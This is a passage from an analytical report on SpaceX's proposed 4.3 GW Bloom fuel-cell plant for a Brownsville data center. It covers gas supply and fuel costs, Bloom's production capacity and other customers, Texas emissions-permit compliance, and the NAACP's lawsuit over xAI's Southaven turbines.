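Gas wells would be a poor way to supply the fuel cells. A good well in South Texas might produce 10 million cubic feet a day at first and much less within a year or two. SpaceX would need about 70 such wells to start with, and would have to keep drilling as their output fell.

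The public record includes a rocket-fuel pipeline and an abandoned drilling plan, but no gas supply for the data center. Voltgrid News concludes that "the constraint is fuel, not wires." A pipeline permit from the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas in the state, would be the clearest sign that the data center was getting a gas supply.

### The fuel bill

At full output and its lifetime average efficiency, the plant would use about 264 trillion Btu of gas a year. That would cost about $920 million a year at $3.50 per million Btu, the price assumed earlier for comparing fuel cells with turbines. The second column shows the cost if SpaceX kept as much capacity in reserve as Project Jupiter's developers propose.

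| Gas price per million Btu | Full output | 65% output |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $0.53 billion | $0.34 billion |
| $3.50 | $0.92 billion | $0.60 billion |
| $5.00 | $1.32 billion | $0.86 billion |
| $8.00 | $2.11 billion | $1.37 billion |

At full output, each $1 increase in the gas price per million Btu adds $264 million a year to the cost of fuel. Pipeline charges would be extra, and a charge of 25 cents per million Btu would add $66 million a year. The export terminals may raise local prices as they open, because they will compete for the same gas at Agua Dulce.

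SpaceX could probably afford any of these prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt of current Nvidia systems rents for $12 billion a year, which implies annual revenue of more than $30 billion for the site. Fuel would cost less than 3% of that at $3.50 and less than 7% at $8.

Short price spikes could still be expensive. Texas spot prices stayed above $100 per million Btu for several days during the 2021 freeze. A week at that price would cost SpaceX about $500 million if it bought all its gas on the daily market, so a company in its position would normally fix most of the price in advance.

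### How much Bloom can make

Bloom Energy's managers said in October 2025 that the company would double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, according to Utility Dive's *Increasing capacity to meet demand*. Bloom gives the same figure in its slides, which show that it makes the cells at a factory in Fremont, California, and does final assembly in Newark, Delaware. Bloom reportedly wants to reach 4 to 5 GW a year by the end of 2027, but that target does not appear in its February or July results.

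Bloom's sales suggest that it has been shipping less than its factories could make. Kindig (2025) quotes managers as saying that 2 GW of capacity would support about four times the company's 2025 revenue. Bloom Energy (2026) reported revenue of $2.02 billion for that year, so 2 GW should bring in about $8 billion, or $4,000 per kilowatt.

Bloom earned $1.24 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and raised its forecast for the year to between $4.4 billion and $4.6 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026). At $4,000 per kilowatt, that revenue corresponds to about 1.2 GW a year. Its equipment sales of $1.07 billion correspond to 1.4 GW a year at $3,000 per kilowatt. Bloom was therefore probably shipping about 1.3 GW a year, though customers' schedules may have limited shipments as much as factory capacity did.

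Bloom Energy says it can expand fast enough. Managers said in July that capacity was not a constraint and that investment in new capacity pays for itself within months, according to StatementDog's *Bloom Energy Corporation (BE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October, founder and chief executive KR Sridhar said Bloom would never delay a customer's data center, according to 董, in *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！”AI缺电焦虑引爆业绩，“储能妖股”Bloom Energy Q3营收狂飙138%*.

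Bloom's accounts partly support them. Bloom Energy (2026) valued the company's property, plant and equipment at $443 million in June, which is very little for a manufacturer with a gigawatt or more of yearly capacity. The company spent $78 million on such assets in the first half of the year. The cash-flow figures that 董 reports imply that it spent about another $154 million in the third quarter, so the expansion is real and speeding up. Bloom also lists supply shortages and its ability to raise production among its risks. Such warnings are routine, but nobody has made solid oxide fuel cells at this rate before.

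A shortage of scandium could limit fuel cell production. Bloom uses the metal in its electrolyte, and the world produces only tens of tons a year. Bloom's managers said in July that they knew of enough scandium to make 25 GW of fuel cells without relying on China. SpaceX's plant would use about a sixth of that.

Replacement stacks will also take up manufacturing capacity. If stacks last five years, a 4.3 GW plant would eventually need about 0.86 GW of new ones every year. Maintaining this one plant would then use more than two fifths of a manufacturing capacity of 2 GW a year.

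### The other customers

SpaceX would be joining a queue. The table lists Bloom's main data center and utility agreements, mostly from Voltgrid News.

| Customer | Amount | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | up to 2.8 GW | 1.2 GW under contract in April 2026 |
| American Electric Power (AEP), a utility | up to 1 GW | began with an order for 100 MW |
| NTT Data, a Japanese technology company | 900 MW | first shipments in 2027 |
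| Quanta, a Taiwanese server maker | two systems | $367 million purchase |
| California Resources, an oil and gas company | 1 GW or more | non-binding agreement to study it |
| SpaceX | about 4.3 GW | permit application only |

Oracle, AEP and NTT Data could together take up to 4.7 GW, more than two years of Bloom's production at 2 GW a year. Bloom has already delivered some of this, and "up to" orders often end up smaller. Oracle's total probably includes the 2.45 GW that Hunterbrook reports for its New Mexico site, Project Jupiter. AEP has also announced up to 700 MW of fuel cells with carbon capture, which may or may not be part of its 1 GW.

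Bloom Energy had a total backlog of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, a figure press reports still often cite nearly a year later. Only about $6 billion of it was for products, and the remaining $14 billion was presumably for long-term maintenance. At $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, the product backlog came to 1.5 to 2 GW, so a 4.3 GW order from SpaceX would have been at least twice as large.

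Bloom's managers said in July that the company's contracts allow it to move equipment from a delayed project to another customer. If New Mexico keeps Oracle waiting for Project Jupiter's permit, SpaceX could conceivably get units made for that site, although Oracle would have to agree or miss its own delivery dates.

### How long 4.3 GW would take

The delivery time depends on how many fuel cells Bloom makes and what share of them SpaceX gets. Bloom could give one new customer about half of its output at most without breaking promises to others. A quarter seems more realistic while Oracle and NTT Data are also waiting for fuel cells. The delivery times below are measured from the start of 2027.

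| Bloom's yearly output | SpaceX gets half | SpaceX gets a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 GW, the recent rate implied by sales | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 2 GW, the stated capacity | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Rising from 2 to 4.5 GW during 2027, then steady | 2.2 years | 4.1 years |

If Bloom meets its reported goal, SpaceX could have all its fuel cells between early 2029 and early 2031. Without another large expansion, supplying the plant would take most of a decade, unless Bloom put SpaceX ahead of nearly all its other customers. Bloom would have a strong incentive to expand for an order this big, so the last row is plausible, but it assumes that the new production lines run at full speed from the beginning of 2028.

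Bloom's quickest projects are little help in estimating how long a plant of this size would take. Sridhar said that the company delivered power to an Oracle site in Utah in under two months, and had first power ready in New Jersey two months after the local planning board approved a project for the cloud company Nebius. Those times are for first power, which SpaceX could also get quickly. Sridhar also said that Bloom's systems need no air pollution permit, but 13,000 of them in Texas do need one.

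Installation could cause further delays. In July, Bloom Energy listed a new risk: a move toward only advising on installation, especially at large sites. SpaceX might therefore have to place and connect the units itself. This may suit SpaceX, which has more experience of building power plants quickly than most of Bloom's customers.

The Brownsville fuel cells can't contribute much to SpaceX's computing goal for 2027. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) puts that goal at about 13 GW, with 3.6 GW under construction in early November and more than 9 GW of capacity identified. Even if Bloom expands rapidly, half of its 2027 output would be about 1.6 GW. SpaceX must be counting on turbines and the grid for nearly all the rest.

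### What the fuel cells would cost

Bloom's other sales give a range for the price. AEP announced in January that it would pay about $2.65 billion for a large part of the 900 MW remaining under its agreement, or at least $2,900 per kilowatt. Bloom's managers expect revenue of about $4,000 per kilowatt from 2 GW of capacity, including installation and some maintenance. At $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, SpaceX's fuel cells would cost $12.9 billion to $17.2 billion.

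Maintenance, including replacement stacks, would cost nearly as much again over the plant's life. Bloom earned $228 million from service in 2025. It has deployed more than 1.5 GW of fuel cells according to its data sheet, or more than 2.05 GW according to its slides, so customers paid roughly $110 to $150 per kilowatt that year. At those rates, SpaceX would pay $480 million to $650 million a year for 4.3 GW.

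| Cost over 20 years | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | $12.9 billion | $17.2 billion |
| Installation, at Bloom's 2025 ratio to product sales | $1.7 billion | included above |
| Service and replacement stacks | $9.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Total without gas | $24.2 billion | $30.3 billion |

These are rough figures. SpaceX could negotiate a discount for such a large order, and the higher price includes a little service. The 30% federal tax credit for fuel cells would cut the cost by another $4 billion to $5 billion if the plant qualified. Gas at $3.50 would add about $18 billion over the same period.

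The $24 billion that SpaceX estimates for the project's initial stages can't cover 4.3 GW of fuel cells and the computers they would power. The fuel cells alone would cost more than half of that, leaving at most $11 billion for buildings, turbines and chips. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, $11 billion would buy about 0.2 GW of AI capacity. The $24 billion must therefore cover either a small first block of fuel cells or none at all.

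SpaceX could spread the cost over many years by letting an outside investor own the fuel cells. In 2025, 44% of Bloom's revenue came from related parties, which include joint ventures with the investment firm Brookfield.

Faster delivery could justify the fuel cells' high price. Sridhar quoted the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, as saying that each quarter of delay costs a one-gigawatt data center $10 billion in lost revenue. SemiAnalysis's rental estimate implies a loss of about $3 billion. Even at the lower figure, fuel cells that cost $1,500 more per kilowatt than turbines would recover the difference by arriving six or seven weeks sooner.

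### Whether SpaceX has ordered them

The application is good evidence that SpaceX is seriously considering Bloom's equipment, because an applicant has to give TCEQ emission rates for particular machines. It is much weaker evidence of a sale. SpaceX didn't need Bloom's help to apply, since the application's emissions totals match the rates on a public data sheet.

Developers also change their plans after applying, as Project Jupiter's did when they switched from turbines to fuel cells. SpaceX would find it harder to switch away from Bloom, because few other machines could supply 4.3 GW and stay under the emissions threshold. Bloom's managers claim the company has more than 90% of its market in data centers. That gives Bloom a strong position if the two companies are still negotiating a price.

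*SpaceX拟为得州240亿美元数据中心部署约4.3吉瓦Bloom燃料电池* (金融界, 2026) reports that Bloom's shares rose 18% on 30 November. The rise added about $8.6 billion to the company's value, based on the roughly 293 million shares outstanding in June. At Bloom's forecast gross margin of 34%, selling 4.3 GW of fuel cells would earn it $4.4 billion to $5.8 billion before overheads. Investors must therefore have expected more than this one sale, such as years of maintenance income or orders from other companies that follow SpaceX's example.

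Bloom Energy's shares rose another 7% the next morning (Moadel, 2026, *Bloom Energy Climbs 7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX Taps It*). Shares of FuelCell Energy, a rival with no known part in the project, also rose, so the second rise is weaker evidence of what investors thought of SpaceX's plans. Neither company had announced a contract by early December.

A firm order would show up in Bloom's accounts. For example, *Revenue Recognition*, a note to its 2025 accounts, describes signed statements of work with a "key hyperscaler," a very large data center company that is most likely Oracle. Bloom also gave that customer a warrant (a right to buy its shares) worth $55.9 million. By the end of 2025, Bloom had deducted $15.9 million of that from its revenue, in proportion to the work done.

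*Commitments and Contingencies*, another note in Bloom's accounts, shows that a customer may ask Bloom for a financial guarantee. In December 2024 Bloom provided a $100 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if Bloom failed to perform, to back the supply of 100 MW. At the same rate, a guarantee for 4.3 GW would be $4.3 billion, well above the $2.7 billion in cash that Bloom held in June. SpaceX would probably have to accept less protection or take delivery in stages.

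Customer deposits may be the easiest sign to spot. Bloom's deposits and deferred revenue came to $445 million at the end of June, up from $144 million six months earlier. A 10% deposit on SpaceX's full order would be at least $1.3 billion. If SpaceX pays one before the end of December, it should show up in Bloom's fourth-quarter results, which will probably come out in February.

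## Checking that the plant keeps to its permit

SpaceX would have to show each year that about 13,230 fuel cell units together stay within one set of limits. Their calculated carbon monoxide emissions at full output are 244.8 tons a year, and the 245 tons that SpaceX stated would become a binding limit if it used the standard permit. The extra day in a leap year would add about 0.7 tons, so SpaceX could break its permit while still below the 250-ton threshold for major source review.

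### Tests, meters and logs

Published accounts of the application don't describe how SpaceX would measure emissions, so Texas's general rules are the best guide. Under a standard permit, a company must keep enough records to demonstrate compliance and must show them to Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) staff on request. TCEQ can also order emission tests at the company's expense.

Under the standard permit for power generation, the manufacturer or operator must certify each unit's NOx emission rate and renew the certification every 16,000 running hours, or about every 22 months of continuous running. The operator can renew it through new tests or by following a maintenance schedule that the manufacturer vouches for. The permit has no equivalent rule for carbon monoxide, so TCEQ would have to add one to SpaceX's approval.

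| Evidence | Does Texas require it? | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Emission tests on a sample of units | one option for NOx; for carbon monoxide, only if TCEQ asks | the true emission rate |
| Gas and electricity meters | in practice, as part of the compliance records | total output and loss of efficiency |
| Maintenance logs | yes, if SpaceX uses them to renew certification | which units are old or faulty |
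| Twelve-month totals | in practice, to compare with a yearly limit | whether the calculated total is within the limit |
| Inspections | when TCEQ chooses | whether equipment and records match the permit |
| Federal operating permit reports | yes, once that permit is in force | violations the company knows about |

SpaceX would most likely calculate its total carbon monoxide emissions by multiplying Bloom's emission rate by the amount of electricity the plant generates. That calculation could almost never show a breach, because the plant can't generate more electricity than its nameplate capacity allows. A real breach would appear only after someone checked whether the fuel cells emit more than Bloom's rate.

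The gas meters would probably give the first warning. A rise in gas use per megawatt-hour would suggest that the stacks were aging and that their carbon monoxide rate might be rising too. If both rose steadily by 4% a year, in line with the voltage loss in the Jülich laboratory stack, the plant would emit about 250 tons of carbon monoxide in its first year at full output. The calculation based on Bloom's rate would still give 245 tons.

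Emission tests would be the next check. If the standard deviation of emissions between units is about 20%, the average of *n* tests has a standard error of 20%/√*n*. A crew would then have to test about 270 units to be 95% confident that the plant's average is less than 2% above the measured average. If the standard deviation is 10%, testing about 70 units would be enough.

Even that many tests might not show whether the plant keeps to its permit, because the exhaust probably contains only one to three parts per million of carbon monoxide. At those levels, the EPA's usual test method allows instrument errors of about half a part per million, which is far more than 2% of the reading. Testing more units doesn't remove an error that all the tests share. Sampling could detect emissions 50% over the limit, but it couldn't confirm a 5-ton margin. A limit on yearly output would be much easier to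 enforce.

The turbines are easier to monitor, because a few dozen exhaust stacks can be fitted with instruments that measure emissions continuously. Their NOx margin is thin too. The 956 Report puts it at 1.14 tons, or about 22 hours of emissions at full output and the standard permit's emission rate.

Once the plants had their federal operating permits, SpaceX would have to report any deviations every six months, and a company official would have to certify compliance every year. A knowingly false certification is a crime. But federal law gives a new plant up to a year to apply for this permit, and agencies often take another year or more to decide, so the fuel cells could run for two years before the first certification.

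### What outsiders can check

An Energy Server is more than 29 feet long, so an analyst could count the units in good commercial satellite images and multiply by 325 kilowatts to get the installed capacity. The images could also show roughly when the units arrived, but not how much gas they were using or what was in their exhaust.

Thermal images can show which units are running. In their *Complaint* (2026) against xAI, the NAACP and its Mississippi conference cite aerial photographs and thermal images of xAI's gas plant in Southaven, taken on 31 October 2025. The photographs showed 18 turbines, and the thermal images showed that at least nine of them were running. Assuming that all 18 were running could have doubled the estimate of that day's emissions.

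Photographs can also reveal missing pollution controls, because the catalyst equipment that removes NOx from turbine exhaust includes a large, boxy duct and a stack about three stories tall. According to the NAACP, some of the newer Southaven turbines still lacked complete equipment on 8 January 2026. xAI's consultant had told the state that those turbines wouldn't run until the equipment was ready, so only a thermal image could show whether they were running anyway.

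Public records are often more useful than images. The NAACP got the arrival dates for the first 18 turbines from emails that Trinity Consultants sent to Mississippi regulators. Trinity also prepared SpaceX's turbine application in Texas. Companies can keep some technical information confidential, but federal law makes emissions data public. In a Texas case, environmental groups used ExxonMobil's own reports to prove thousands of violations at its Baytown complex. The Fifth Circuit left a $14.25 million penalty in place in 2024.

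Air monitors would do little to check the carbon monoxide limit, because the peak increase estimated earlier is about 0.04 parts per million and ordinary traffic can cause larger changes. For fine particles, a year of readings from good monitors on both sides of the plant might detect an increase of about one microgram at the fence. Those readings couldn't easily distinguish particles from the fuel cells from those from the turbines.

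A large methane leak would be easier to find. If 2% of the plant's gas escaped, it would leak about 12 tons of methane an hour. Some satellites can detect a single leak of about 0.1 tons an hour in good conditions, though many small leaks spread across the tract would be harder to detect.

### Turbines installed before the permit

The Cleanview satellite images that Thomas describes show SpaceX installing turbines near Brownsville before the 16 November permit, but they don't show whether the turbines ran.

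Texas bars companies from starting construction without authorization, but TCEQ generally lets them clear and level land, build roads and lay utility lines first. It treats foundations and equipment for the facility itself as construction. SpaceX could defend storing turbines on the site more easily than setting them in place and connecting them.

SpaceX answered the environmental groups' complaint by saying that federal law allows such turbines for up to a year without a permit. This argument depends on treating the turbines as mobile equipment. Whether they are mobile could also matter under state law, because Texas defines a facility as something that is or contains a stationary source. But SpaceX had registered these turbines as a power plant, and a federal judge in Mississippi had rejected a similar argument from xAI two weeks before the groups complained.

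TCEQ's approval would not legalize work done before it, so the agency could still fine SpaceX for the days it worked without approval if it agreed that the company had started too soon. The installation doesn't directly affect whether the fuel cells meet the emission limits, but it gives TCEQ a good reason to inspect the site before approving them.

### Memphis and Southaven

xAI had used turbines without permits before SpaceX bought it. The counts below come mainly from the NAACP, with the June figure from court filings and the July figure from SemiAnalysis.

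| Date | Site | Turbines installed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 16 |
| 31 March 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 35 |
| 1 August 2025 | Southaven | 3 |
| 31 October 2025 | Southaven | 18 |
| 18 December 2025 | Southaven | 27 |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 57 |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 |

The total capacity of the Memphis turbines grew from about 105 MW to 421 MW before xAI's subsidiary obtained a permit. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department approved 15 turbines with a combined NOx limit of 87 tons a year. The NAACP and a local group appealed, and the county's air pollution board voted six to one in December to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to a timeline in the unsigned *Wiki/Primary documents*.

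By then xAI was building across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On 29 July 2025, the state's environmental regulator agreed in a letter that the turbines there needed no permit if each stayed on a trailer and left within twelve months. The first three turbines were on site three days later.

In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines, with 1,200 MW of capacity and a limit of 423.39 tons of NOx a year. The permit didn't cover the 27 temporary turbines already there. Those were to run until the permanent plant was ready in early 2027, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. The permit allows about 0.08 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour, while the NAACP's estimate of 1,700 tons a year for the 27 turbines works out to 0.78.

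### The EPA's turbine rule

The EPA issued new emission standards for gas turbines in January 2026. They include a category for temporary turbines that stay in one place for up to two years, so a turbine doesn't count as mobile just because it's called temporary.

The *Wiki/Primary documents* timeline describes the rule as closing the "nonroad engine" loophole. Federal law treats nonroad engines, such as those in construction machinery, as mobile sources. Some portable generators also count as nonroad engines if they stay in one place for less than a year. But an engine covered by the EPA's standards for stationary sources can't be a nonroad engine. The older turbine standards, which the NAACP cites, cover turbines that aren't meant to move while working, even those mounted on a vehicle "for portability."

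"Closing" is probably too strong a word, because companies can still argue about which turbines qualify for the EPA's exclusion for mobile turbines. Large turbines that generate power from a fixed spot for months are unlikely to qualify.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 that it planned to sue, and on 14 April it sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech. It alleges that they built and ran the Southaven plant without state permits or major source review, and that the plant breaks separate rules for toxic pollutants. On 6 May it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continues.

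xAI's main defense is that trailer-mounted turbines are mobile sources, which Mississippi exempts from permits. The NAACP replied that each weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The company also says it relied on the state's written approval. It calls the turbines "truly temporary," pointing to a state order with a retirement date for each one, and says it has removed nearly a dozen.

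The company also argues that the NAACP has no right to sue under the Clean Air Act because the law's provision for citizen suits is unconstitutional. It says only the executive branch can enforce federal law.

xAI says the area officially meets federal limits for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that monitoring and modeling show no violations caused by the turbines. The NAACP says recent ozone readings exceed the limit. Both can be right about ozone, because an official designation can lag behind the readings.

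xAI warned in an October brief that an injunction would effectively shut down its chatbot Grok, cost billions of dollars and disrupt military operations. It added that the site also supports Anthropic's and Google's models. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) describes the brief. Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines* reports that Mississippi backs the company, arguing that the suit threatens the state's power to regulate.

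On 15 June, the Justice Department moved to join the NAACP's pollution suit over xAI's turbines and have it dismissed, citing national security and the president's authority over enforcement. Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join but couldn't end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Fifth Circuit had already refused to pause the case. Four days after Brown's ruling, the government filed its own complaint, seeking a declaration that the suit can't proceed over its objection (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026).

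On 30 October, Judge Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over its gas turbines in Mississippi. Brown wrote that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the state's federally approved rules (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). The judge also upheld the NAACP's right to sue and the constitutionality of citizen suits. The state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that position didn't bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

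Brown has not decided whether xAI owes penalties, and early November coverage reported no ruling on the injunction. The plaintiffs' lawyers now estimate that the enlarged plant's turbines are capable of emitting more than 5,000 tons of NOx a year (Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026)).

### What carries over to the fuel cells

Unlike the Southaven turbines, the fuel cells are something SpaceX applied for in advance. They would emit 57 tons of NOx a year, about 3% of the NAACP's original estimate for Southaven, with almost nine times the capacity. SpaceX also couldn't easily call them mobile, since the nonroad exemption is for internal combustion engines.

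The fuel cells and the Southaven turbines differ less in fine-particle emissions than in NOx. The fuel cells could emit about 115 tons of fine particles a year, while the NAACP estimates 180 tons for the first 27 turbines. Low NOx emissions are therefore not a reason to skip local monitoring.

A state agency's approval may not protect a company in federal court. If TCEQ accepts SpaceX's claim that the turbines and fuel cells are separate projects, opponents could ask a federal judge to disagree. Their case would be harder than the NAACP's, because SpaceX would hold a permit, while xAI had only a letter. Brown's decision also doesn't bind judges in Texas, but an appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, whose ruling would bind federal judges in both states.

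Southaven also shows that a company can build much faster than a court can act. The number of turbines more than doubled between February, when the NAACP sent its notice, and July, and the judge didn't rule on xAI's motion to dismiss until the end of October. At Brownsville, TCEQ would have far more influence before construction than afterward, so it should settle the testing rules and any output limit in the permit.

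The Southaven figures are more relevant to the Brownsville turbines, which include two of the same models. The NAACP estimates 580 tons of carbon monoxide a year from 495 MW, or about 0.27 pounds per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the Brownsville turbines would exceed 250 tons a year if their output averaged more than about 213 MW. The estimate comes from the company's opponents, and better catalysts could cut the rate substantially, but the estimate is a good reason for TCEQ to monitor the turbines' carbon monoxide as closely as their NOx.

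### Penalties and other remedies

TCEQ can fine a company up to $40,000 a day for each violation. The state attorney general can instead seek up to $25,000 a day in court, along with an order to stop the violation. Under federal law, the EPA or a citizen group can seek up to $124,426 a day, though judges usually award less than the maximum. If the plant exceeded a yearly limit, the parties could argue over how many days to count.

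Fines alone would be a weak deterrent. The maximum federal fine for one violation lasting a full year is about $45 million, roughly what the site would earn in half a day at SemiAnalysis's rental prices. A court order to shut units down would cost SpaceX far more.

If tests showed that the fuel cells emitted slightly too much carbon monoxide, TCEQ would probably order SpaceX to reduce output, replace old stacks sooner or add catalysts. Cutting output by a few percent would fix a small excess. It would be more serious if the plant were found to have been a major source all along, because SpaceX might then have to complete the air modeling and control review it had avoided, after the plant was already built.

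Neighbors can also sue over problems that the air permit doesn't cover. Residents near the Southaven plant filed a class action in June over near-constant noise and vibration, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Fuel cells vibrate much less than turbines, but SpaceX could still face a similar claim if its equipment kept people awake, even if it met every emission limit.
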